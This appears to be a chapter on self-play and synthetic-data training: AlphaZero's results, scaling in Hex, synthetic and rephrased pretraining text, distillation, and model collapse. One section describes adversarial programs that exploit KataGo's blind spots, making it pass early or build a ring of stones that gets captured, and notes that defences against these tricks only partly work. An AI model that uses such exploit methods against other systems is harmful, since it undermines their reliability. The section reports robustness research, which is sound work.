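AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the results below. The last column converts the match scores into Elo.

| Game | Training time | Passed an earlier champion | Final match | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish | About 50 |
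| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo | About 400 |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo's Lee Sedol version, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero | About 80 |

The chess lead looks small partly because strong players draw so often, and it also depends on the match conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier match in which each program had one minute per move and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing its analysis. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 points.

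AlphaZero's training times were short, but they required a great deal of computing. Nearly all of the hardware produced data, with 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generating games and 16 newer ones training the network. The nine-hour chess run on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one chip, and the Go run equals 178 years. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the chess run at about 44 million games.

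### Strength and compute in Hex

DeepMind's papers do not report how much playing strength increased with each additional unit of computing. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, which has boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions during training, and set perfect play at zero Elo.

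Every training run started from random play, improved, and then levelled off. The best model at each level of compute, across all network sizes, improved more steadily, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The gains stopped at perfect play, which took seven times as much compute to reach for each step up in board size. On the 9×9 board, reaching it still took less than three hours on one graphics card. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found a similar relation between Elo and compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

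The feedback between network and search therefore did not make progress explosive. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 500 points, the second 500 points require ten times as much compute as the first. Jones also found that a model trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength. The sharpening of language models also relies on replacing search with training.

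### Why did the loop work?

Exact rules let a program simulate any line of play without error and with very little computation. AlphaGo Zero had no examples of good play, but its designers specified which moves were legal, how each move changed the board and how the game was scored. The search could therefore test the network's proposed moves by simulating them under the actual rules of Go.

Every game also had a definite result. This took some care even in Go, because the usual human scoring methods are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders. Silver and colleagues trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give any final position a score, and stopped any game that reached 722 moves.

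In self-play, the opponent was always as strong as the program, so the difficulty rose with the program's ability. A beginner who plays only a champion loses every game and learns little from the results, for the same reason that *STaR* learned nothing from problems it always got wrong. The result of an even game without draws carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits.

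Go has no dice to vary the games, so AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the network's move probabilities and chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random. Few tasks outside games meet all these conditions, and self-play by language models and AlphaProof, DeepMind's later theorem-proving system, needed substitutes for some of them.

### Narrow skill and hidden weaknesses

The gains did not carry over from one game to another. DeepMind used the same learning method, AlphaZero, for every game but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind's 2018 article *AlphaZero* acknowledges that AI systems that are highly skilled at a task often fail when the task changes slightly.

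Self-play also left programs with serious weaknesses in Go itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

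The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked that method, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting, and 72% when it searched ten million. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

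Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions of this kind as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

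| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds and the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

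The defences helped, particularly when the defender searched more. But nine rounds did not make the program safe, despite the 4%, because a different adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move. The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the ring weakness because changing the type of network did not remove it, but they cannot rule out a problem with deep learning in general. Their explanation resembles Tesauro's 1995 warning that if a program plays only opponents that choose moves as it does, it is unlikely to explore positions that neither would choose.

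One proposed defense is to train against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks. This would be difficult because finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

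## How much do models gain from text written by other models?

Developers who want synthetic text for pretraining usually rely on another model that already writes well, because there are no rules for judging whether a page of prose is worth learning from, as there are for deciding who won a game of Go. This model, the writer, either composes new text from what it learned in training or rewrites real web pages. The model that trains on the result is the student. Researchers measure the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

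### Textbooks from scratch

Microsoft's phi models made synthetic textbooks well known. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion weights, on less than seven billion tokens. About six billion were real code and discussion that a filter had selected as instructive, and up to a billion came from Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. Repeated requests for a textbook tend to produce the same lessons, so the researchers varied the topic and the intended reader. They then fine-tuned the model on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

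On HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions from a description, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in one attempt. StarCoder, which has more than ten times as many weights and was trained on over a hundred times as much data, solved 33.6%. Gunasekar and colleagues list a score of 47% for GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's synthetic training text, so phi-1 slightly outperformed it on this test.

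The synthetic textbooks contributed less to this than the title suggests. A version with 350 million weights scored 12.2% after training on unfiltered code, 17.7% on filtered code, and 20.1% on filtered code plus the textbooks. Filtering the human-written code therefore added more than twice as many points as adding the textbooks. The exercises had the largest effect, raising the bigger model's score from 29% to 50.6%, but they have the same format as HumanEval. The researchers removed exercises that resembled test problems, but a model can still benefit from practising the format.

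### Rewriting the web

A model needs less knowledge to rephrase existing text than to write a textbook. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to rewrite pages from C4, a collection of web text, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because longer ones tended to lose information. A model with 1.3 billion weights learned about three times as fast from an equal mix of real and rewritten text as from C4 alone. Doubling the real text from 85 to 170 billion tokens did not produce a similar gain, and the average score on eight general tests stayed at about 47%.

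In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA applied rephrasing on a much larger scale. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in their dataset. It rewrote low-quality pages to remove noise and errors. It turned high-quality pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions and lists of facts, so the student model read several versions of a page instead of the same page repeatedly. A student with 8 billion weights, trained on the best part of the dataset, scored 59.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 53.4% for the same design trained on DCLM, a leading open dataset.

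In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) report still larger gains from a greater variety of formats. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on a mix containing 40% synthetic text averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% when trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and 61.1% when trained with NVIDIA's synthetic text. The *BeyondWeb* mix needed 23 billion training tokens to match the result from 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speed-up. *BeyondWeb* also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, a Chinese model, with GPT-5 and Grok among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it.

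These headline figures combine several changes. NVIDIA's team both added synthetic text and improved its filters, while DatologyAI rewrote carefully selected pages but compared them with a lightly selected collection. The table gives a comparison from each study that comes closer to isolating the effect of the synthetic text. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Writer | Student's weights | Synthetic text | Baseline | Change in score |
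|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunasekar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 350 million | About a seventh | The filtered code alone | 17.7% to 20.1% |
| Maini and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1.3 billion | Half | C4 alone | 47.4% to 49.4% |
| Su and colleagues | Mistral NeMo 12B | 8 billion | In place of four of the eight copies of each good page | All eight copies | 55.8% to 56.7% |
| *BeyondWeb* | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 billion | Half | The same pages, read twice | 45.5% to 49.2% |

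Gains of one to four points are useful but much smaller than the headlines suggest. In NVIDIA's case, rewriting the poor pages raised the average score by 1.5 points but lowered the MMLU score by 1.1, and replacing copies of good pages raised MMLU by only 0.2. Most of the 5.6-point lead on MMLU therefore probably came from better selection of human text.

Some of the gain may also come from knowledge that the rephrasing model added to the text. In the experiment with C4, the largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral corrected such errors while rephrasing. The average gain was 2.0 points across all eight tests and 1.4 points without TruthfulQA.

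The speed-ups also leave out the computing time needed to generate the text. The same researchers estimate that producing 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours on one graphics processor, while training the student took about 6,000. For a single small student, generating the text therefore took more computing time than it saved. It saves time overall when a developer trains a much larger model or uses the text many times. Using a faster model to generate the text also helps. A model with 1.8 billion weights generated text three times as fast as Mistral, and its text worked about as well.

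### How much should be synthetic?

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion weights on different mixtures. They compared the models by loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over a body of unseen text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. For a student of fixed size, they fitted the curve

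$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

to the results. $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly more data helps, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

With large amounts of data, training on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times as fast as training on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. Synthetic text is cleaner and more uniform than real text, so a model trained only on it sees few unusual symbols, formats and styles. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and higher in larger ones.

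The speed-up is relative to unfiltered web text. Developers who already filter their data would probably gain less, because rephrasing does some of the same cleaning. Kang and colleagues measured loss, not task performance, and found that larger students tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well. But they saw no sign of model collapse from a single generation of rephrased text, and their estimates of $E$ were lower for every mixture than for web text alone. If those estimates hold beyond the sizes tested, the benefit would persist even when real text is plentiful.

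### Many versions of the same page

Rephrasing could matter more as developers run short of new human text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied an extreme case by training a student model of 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens of real text, with no limit on computing. Using the real text alone, they carefully tuned the training settings, including the number of passes through the text, and reached a loss of 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, rephrase every page up to 32 times. With all 32 versions, the loss fell to 3.41.

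To express this as an amount of data, the researchers used an earlier estimate that the loss with unlimited computing follows $1.30/D^{0.23} + 1.89$. Solving for $D$ at both losses and dividing gives

$$\left(\frac{3.55 - 1.89}{3.41 - 1.89}\right)^{1/0.23} \approx 1.47$$

which agrees with their figure of 1.48 apart from rounding. The baseline would need about half as much real text again to do equally well. This counts only the student's own 200 million tokens and leaves out everything Meta used to train the writer.

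The benefit had nearly levelled off by 32 versions. The researchers got further by joining all the rephrased versions of a page end to end, followed by the original, into one long "megadoc", which raised data efficiency to 1.64. In another variant, a model added passages to the original page that supplied background and reasoning for what came next, and efficiency reached 1.80. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by 5% with plain rephrasing, 6% with joined versions and 9% with inserted reasoning.

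Placing the original last worked better than placing it first. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model learns more from recovering a detailed page from simpler versions than from simplifying it. Megadocs also let the student train about five times as long before it began to memorize the data. When the researchers used the training settings that suited plain rephrasing, megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) also reports that organizing synthetic textbooks as whole books improves them, but it trained each variant only once, so the improvement could be due to chance.

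Llama was more than 25 times the size of the student, so the student may just have been absorbing what Llama knew. The researchers used a large writer because their own models could not reliably follow an instruction to rephrase, and training a capable writer from scratch would have cost too much. They give some reasons to think the result does not depend on the difference in size. The same synthetic text reduced loss by more in a larger student with 1.5 billion weights, although a stronger student might be expected to have less to learn from the same writer. This is suggestive, but the larger student had also seen only 200 million real tokens and was still far behind Llama. It may simply have been better at absorbing Llama's knowledge.

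### Distillation

Distillation aims to transfer ability by training a student model on a stronger model's answers, often including the full working. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, compared this with reinforcement learning in its 2025 report on R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. It trained two copies of the same open model, which has 32 billion weights. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one copy solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in a single attempt. The other copy trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and solved 72.6%.

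A worked solution gives the student far more information than a right-or-wrong reward because it shows what to write at every step, even for problems the student would never have solved by itself. But DeepSeek first had to train R1, which learned its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

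This makes distillation attractive to companies that are behind. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that the major companies routinely distill their biggest models into smaller, cheaper ones, and that a smaller company can in effect multiply its computing power severalfold by training on another company's outputs. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models' outputs.

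In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Sources disagree about how much this has narrowed the gap between the two countries' models. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

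Both sides can be right about the practice and still disagree about how much it helps. DeepSeek's comparison shows that a stronger model's solutions can give a small student model a 25-point advantage, so a large effect is plausible. But it does not measure the effect for a company that also has its own researchers, data and reinforcement learning. That would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs, and neither account in the Reuters report is based on such a comparison. The number of queries sent to American models does not measure the effect either, because how much the answers help depends on what the student could already do.

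### Catching up and moving ahead

When a student model catches up with its teacher, that doesn't show that the best existing model can produce a better one. Phi-1 did surpass GPT-3.5, but only on one narrow test after training on that kind of problem, and it was worse for general use. For self-improvement, the more interesting results come from cases where the model writing the training text has little or no knowledge that the student lacks.

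*BeyondWeb* comes close to testing whether a model can gain from text written by a model no stronger than itself. A Llama model with one billion weights rephrased pages to train a student of the same size and design. The student's average score rose from 45.5% to 47.3%, about half the gain it got when a model with eight billion weights did the rephrasing. The one-billion-weight Llama was still stronger than the student, because Meta had already trained it fully and the student trained on only 20 billion tokens.

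Other experiments in the same study suggest that much of the benefit comes from presenting the same facts more clearly, in several wordings, or as answers to questions, and that the writer's knowledge matters less. When a model with eight billion weights continued web pages in its own words, free to add whatever it knew, the student gained only 0.7 points over rereading the real text, compared with 3.7 points for plain rephrasing. Among four writers from different developers, the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training text.

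The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto that Kim and colleagues describe. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to learn the contents of a small set of human-written articles, 1.3 million tokens in all. Training repeatedly on the articles improved its accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings improved it by 16.6%. No stronger model took part, so the gain came from self-generated data. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the facts came from the articles and the model used computation to absorb more of them.

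Su and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which better data trains better models, which in turn write better data. For rephrasing, that last step looks weak. In tests by Kang and colleagues, text written by a model with 70 billion weights was no better than text from one with eight billion, and for Wikipedia-style rewriting it was worse. DatologyAI's models scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% when trained on text rephrased by models with one, three and eight billion weights. Once a model can rephrase competently, making it more capable barely improves its rephrasing, so the models trained on its text gain little.

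These tests used small student models and fairly easy benchmarks, and the choice of writer may matter more for harder kinds of writing. The reasoning passages in megadocs, for example, produced the largest gains, and they are also where Kim and colleagues worry most that the writer is passing on its own abilities. A flywheel might therefore work better for reasoning than for rephrasing, but it would then need a way to separate good reasoning from bad.

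Rephrasing is also limited by what the existing text contains. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on many skills that take real-world experience to learn. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, so rephrasing existing text cannot supply it.

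## What happens when a model is trained on its own unchecked text?

A model that trains on raw samples of its own text also learns their accidental features. Over many rounds, these errors can build up into model collapse.

### How the errors compound

Suppose the heights in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation, which measures the curve's width, of 10 cm. A program measures $n = 10$ people and fits a new bell curve to their heights $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

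$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \mu_{\text{new}})^2$$

It then draws ten imaginary people from the fitted curve, fits another curve to them, and repeats. Each estimate of the variance, $\sigma^2$, is right on average, but the errors multiply. If one estimate is 20% too low and the next is 20% too high, the variance becomes 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original value. In a typical run the standard deviation falls below 6 cm after ten rounds and to about 0.6 cm after 50. If the mean has stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm falls from one in 44 to about one in 4,500 in the first ten rounds. Larger samples only slow the loss of variance. With 100 people per round, the standard deviation takes about 500 rounds to fall to 0.8 cm.

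Rare patterns in text can vanish in much the same way. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training text, and a particular sentence makes up one in 10,000 of those it writes. A sample of 10,000 sentences will miss that sentence 37% of the time, and no later model can then produce it. If each model is trained on 10,000 sentences from the previous one, the chance that the sentence has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

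*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. It proves that with a fixed sample size the bell curve's width shrinks to zero with probability one. It also describes two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent the data, as a single bell curve cannot represent data with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others.

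In their language test, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on these continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% in every round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

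Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The measured decline was milder than the jackrabbit example suggests. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had still learned much of the task. Some of the narrowing probably also came from beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the text. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it favours common patterns from the start.

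### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the main language experiment, each generation's text replaced the original articles. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to them. Their "real" data were simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round they trained a new model from scratch and had it write as much text as the original collection contained. The table gives the results for a model with nine million weights, which had a loss of 1.82 after training on the original stories. The last column shows how error grows relative to the first round in linear regression, a simpler setting.

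| What each new model trains on | Loss in round 4 | Error in linear regression after $n$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic text, always the same amount | 2.39 | $n$ times |
| Only the latest synthetic text, in growing amounts | 2.18 | $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ times |
| The original and all synthetic text so far | 1.74 | $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ times |

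Accumulation works in the regression case because the data from round $i$ make up only a fraction $1/i$ of the training set when they are added. Their noise therefore shifts the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum of these $1/i^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, over any number of rounds. When the training data are purely synthetic but grow in amount, the corresponding sum has no limit, so the amount of data alone does not explain why accumulation works.

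With replacement, the loss reached 2.91 by round 10. It reached 9.85 when the researchers lowered the temperature, which makes sampling favor the most probable words more strongly. This fits the suspicion about beam search.

Accumulation also gave later models more training, so the fall from 1.82 to 1.74 does not show that the model learned anything from its own stories. With a fifth of the original stories, accumulating until round 4 lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99. Accumulation prevented a decline here, but more training on the real text worked better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave a worse model than using real data alone. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such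 as glasses became rarer.

### Does a small synthetic share still do harm?

A model's error can stay within limits from round to round and yet stop falling as the training set grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied collapse as a change of this kind in the relation between data and performance. Their later paper *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives a formula for the error of a linear model trained on a mixture:

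$$\text{error} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $d$ the number of quantities the model has to learn, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the synthetic share and $c^2$ the average squared gap between synthetic and real answers. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal one, a synthetic share of 10% adds 0.01 to the error, and a share of 1% adds 0.0001. At 1%, the synthetic data would become the larger source of error only after the training set passed 10,000 examples per quantity.

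Dohmatob and colleagues write that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the figure as 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, so either fraction can cause collapse with enough data. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the training set grows very large.

The disagreement arises mainly because the formula holds $c^2$ fixed. In the regression theory of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, each model generates the next round's data, so larger training sets also make the synthetic data more accurate, and the error keeps falling. A fixed gap better describes systematic mistakes that more data will not correct.

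Evidence from language models is less clear than the theory. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the fall in loss, but they expected a plateau to appear only with more data. Kang and colleagues made favourable long-run estimates for rephrased web text, but these are weak evidence about training a model on its own text, because a stronger outside model did the rephrasing.

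Later theoretical work finds that both outcomes are possible. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) still leaves open how much human data is needed, but reports that small fixed shares appear insufficient.

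### What counts as collapse?

Some of this dispute is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. A fourth defines it as a change in how performance improves with more data. The other four concern the model's output, which may lose nearly all variety, lose rare cases, lose or blend whole categories, or include things that never occur in real data.

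Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result is a collapse. In a 2023 experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only unlimited growth in error as collapse, took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

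Even the bell curve has two problems, because its width shrinks and its mean wanders. The mean's average squared distance from its true value grows by $\sigma^2/n$ every round, which is 10 square centimetres in the height example. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because rare cases are lost.

Schaeffer and his colleagues also argue that the worst predictions depend on developers deleting all their real data after each round, which nobody training on the web would do. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three generations. They still consider the loss of rare patterns a serious risk. Schaeffer had already co-written the reply on accumulation, so they are not neutral, but their argument is sound for models trained on the open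 web. It is less reassuring about deliberate self-training, where a developer may well choose to train only on the model's own text.

### Repeated self-training on OLMo-2

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested that case on OLMo-2, a family of capable open models whose pretraining text is public. In each round, a model wrote one billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. They compared texts the model wrote from scratch with texts that continued the first three or 64 tokens of a real document. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

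| Model and real opening | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion weights, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13 billion weights, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion weights, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13 billion weights, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

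No setting produced a gain. The longer opening slowed the smaller model's decline but gave the larger one no clear benefit. The researchers also filtered one round of the smaller model's text by perplexity, a measure of how predictable each passage was to the model itself. They generated three times as much text and kept a third. The average was 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable. Filtering could undo the loss from the first round, but it did not improve on the original model.

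To check that the training settings had not caused the loss, Nakamura and colleagues also continued pretraining on a billion tokens of real text. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 with one collection of text and 66.3 with another, while the larger model's stayed at about 65 with both. Neither model showed the loss when trained on real text.

They found no consistent link between the variety of the synthetic text and the scores, so the narrowing in the bell-curve example may not be the main cause. Lower quality is a more likely cause. When the smaller model wrote without an opening to continue, GPT-4o chose the real pretraining text over the model's in 86% of comparisons in round one and 98% in round three.

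Nakamura and colleagues call the decline "collapse" and consider it inherent in naive self-training. A loss of one or two points over three rounds meets only the weaker definitions of collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues collected.

### When raw text helped

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from text generated with even less guidance. The models wrote about five million tokens, starting from only the marker that opens a text. The researchers did not filter this text for quality and removed only passages that overlapped with test questions. They then trained each model on its own text 40 times. For the Qwen and LLaMA models below, they set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to one millionth. Nakamura and colleagues used a peak rate 60 times as high for the smaller OLMo-2 model.

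Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, improved on reasoning, mathematics and code. Its gains on science questions and on choosing the right ending for a passage lasted throughout training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, text sampled at a high temperature produced a sharp early gain that faded almost completely. Training on an equal amount of ordinary human-written text did not produce the gains in mathematics and code, so extra training alone does not explain them.

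Under the same procedure, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B gained modestly on multiple-choice comprehension, where human-written text often worked as well or better. It made no progress in mathematics and got substantially worse at code.

Qwen's own text helped it more than text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B did. Text from the newer and more capable Qwen3-8B helped even less, and text from LLaMA often did harm. Qwen's text did not generally improve LLaMA either. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the value of synthetic text depends on the match between the model that generates it and the model trained on it. Predictability does not explain this match, because at high temperature Qwen's own text and LLaMA's were almost equally predictable to Qwen on average, but only Qwen's own text helped.

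Their explanation is that the training brings out abilities that a model already has but does not reliably use. Memorization seems an unlikely alternative. After self-training at ten times the learning rate used for Qwen, Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, scored about 2.5 points higher on science questions, but the number of prose passages from its pretraining data that it could continue word for word fell from about 540 to 34. At Qwen's learning rate, neither figure changed much. The explanation also fits an earlier finding, cited in the paper, that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model but not LLaMA or OLMo. But the researchers did not measure the match inside the models, so it remains a hypothesis.

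### New documents from related ones

A model can also write text that makes better use of the real documents it has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, start from the observation that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many are related, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Their method first finds pairs of similar documents, $d_1$ and $d_2$, in the pretraining collection. It then trains the model to write the second from the first, by maximizing

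$$\sum_{(d_1, d_2)} \log p(d_2 \mid d_1)$$

Finally, the model writes new documents based on real ones. For example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines based on a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. A fresh model then trains on both the real and the new documents.

The researchers trained three models, each with three billion weights, on 200 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on only ten billion tokens of real text, repeated 20 times. The bootstrapped model was trained on 75 billion synthetic tokens, used once, and the same real text, repeated 12.5 times. Its average score on six question-answering tests was 2.3 points higher than the baseline's 47.7. The third model, trained on 200 billion different real tokens, scored 5.5 points higher than the baseline. In a larger experiment with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion tokens of training, the synthetic text added 0.8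 points, compared with 1.7 for more real text.

Nobody checked the synthetic documents before training. A later automated check found factual errors in 15% of them in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents. The model still benefited, presumably because seeing the connections helped it more than the errors hurt it.

The loop had outside help from a separate Qwen model, which measured the similarity between documents, although Yang and colleagues think the internal representations of the loop's own model could do this. Their comparison gives the final models the same number of tokens to read, but doesn't count the computing needed to train the writer and generate the text.

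### What separates gain from decay?

Keeping real text in the training mix is the best-supported protection against decay, but it isn't strictly necessary, since Qwen improved without any. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In a network of models that learn from one another, a model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if all its sources trace back to stable ones. A model that keeps retraining on its own latest output has no stable source.

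For a model to improve, rather than just avoid decay, the generated text has to contribute something that earlier training did not. Bootstrapped pretraining makes connections between documents explicit, so that a model can learn them one document at a time. When OLMo-2 continued a web page, it repeated a task it had already practised on trillions of real tokens, and did it less well than the human writers. Qwen's case lies between these two. Its text contained no new facts, but a small amount of gentle training on it apparently made existing skills easier to use.

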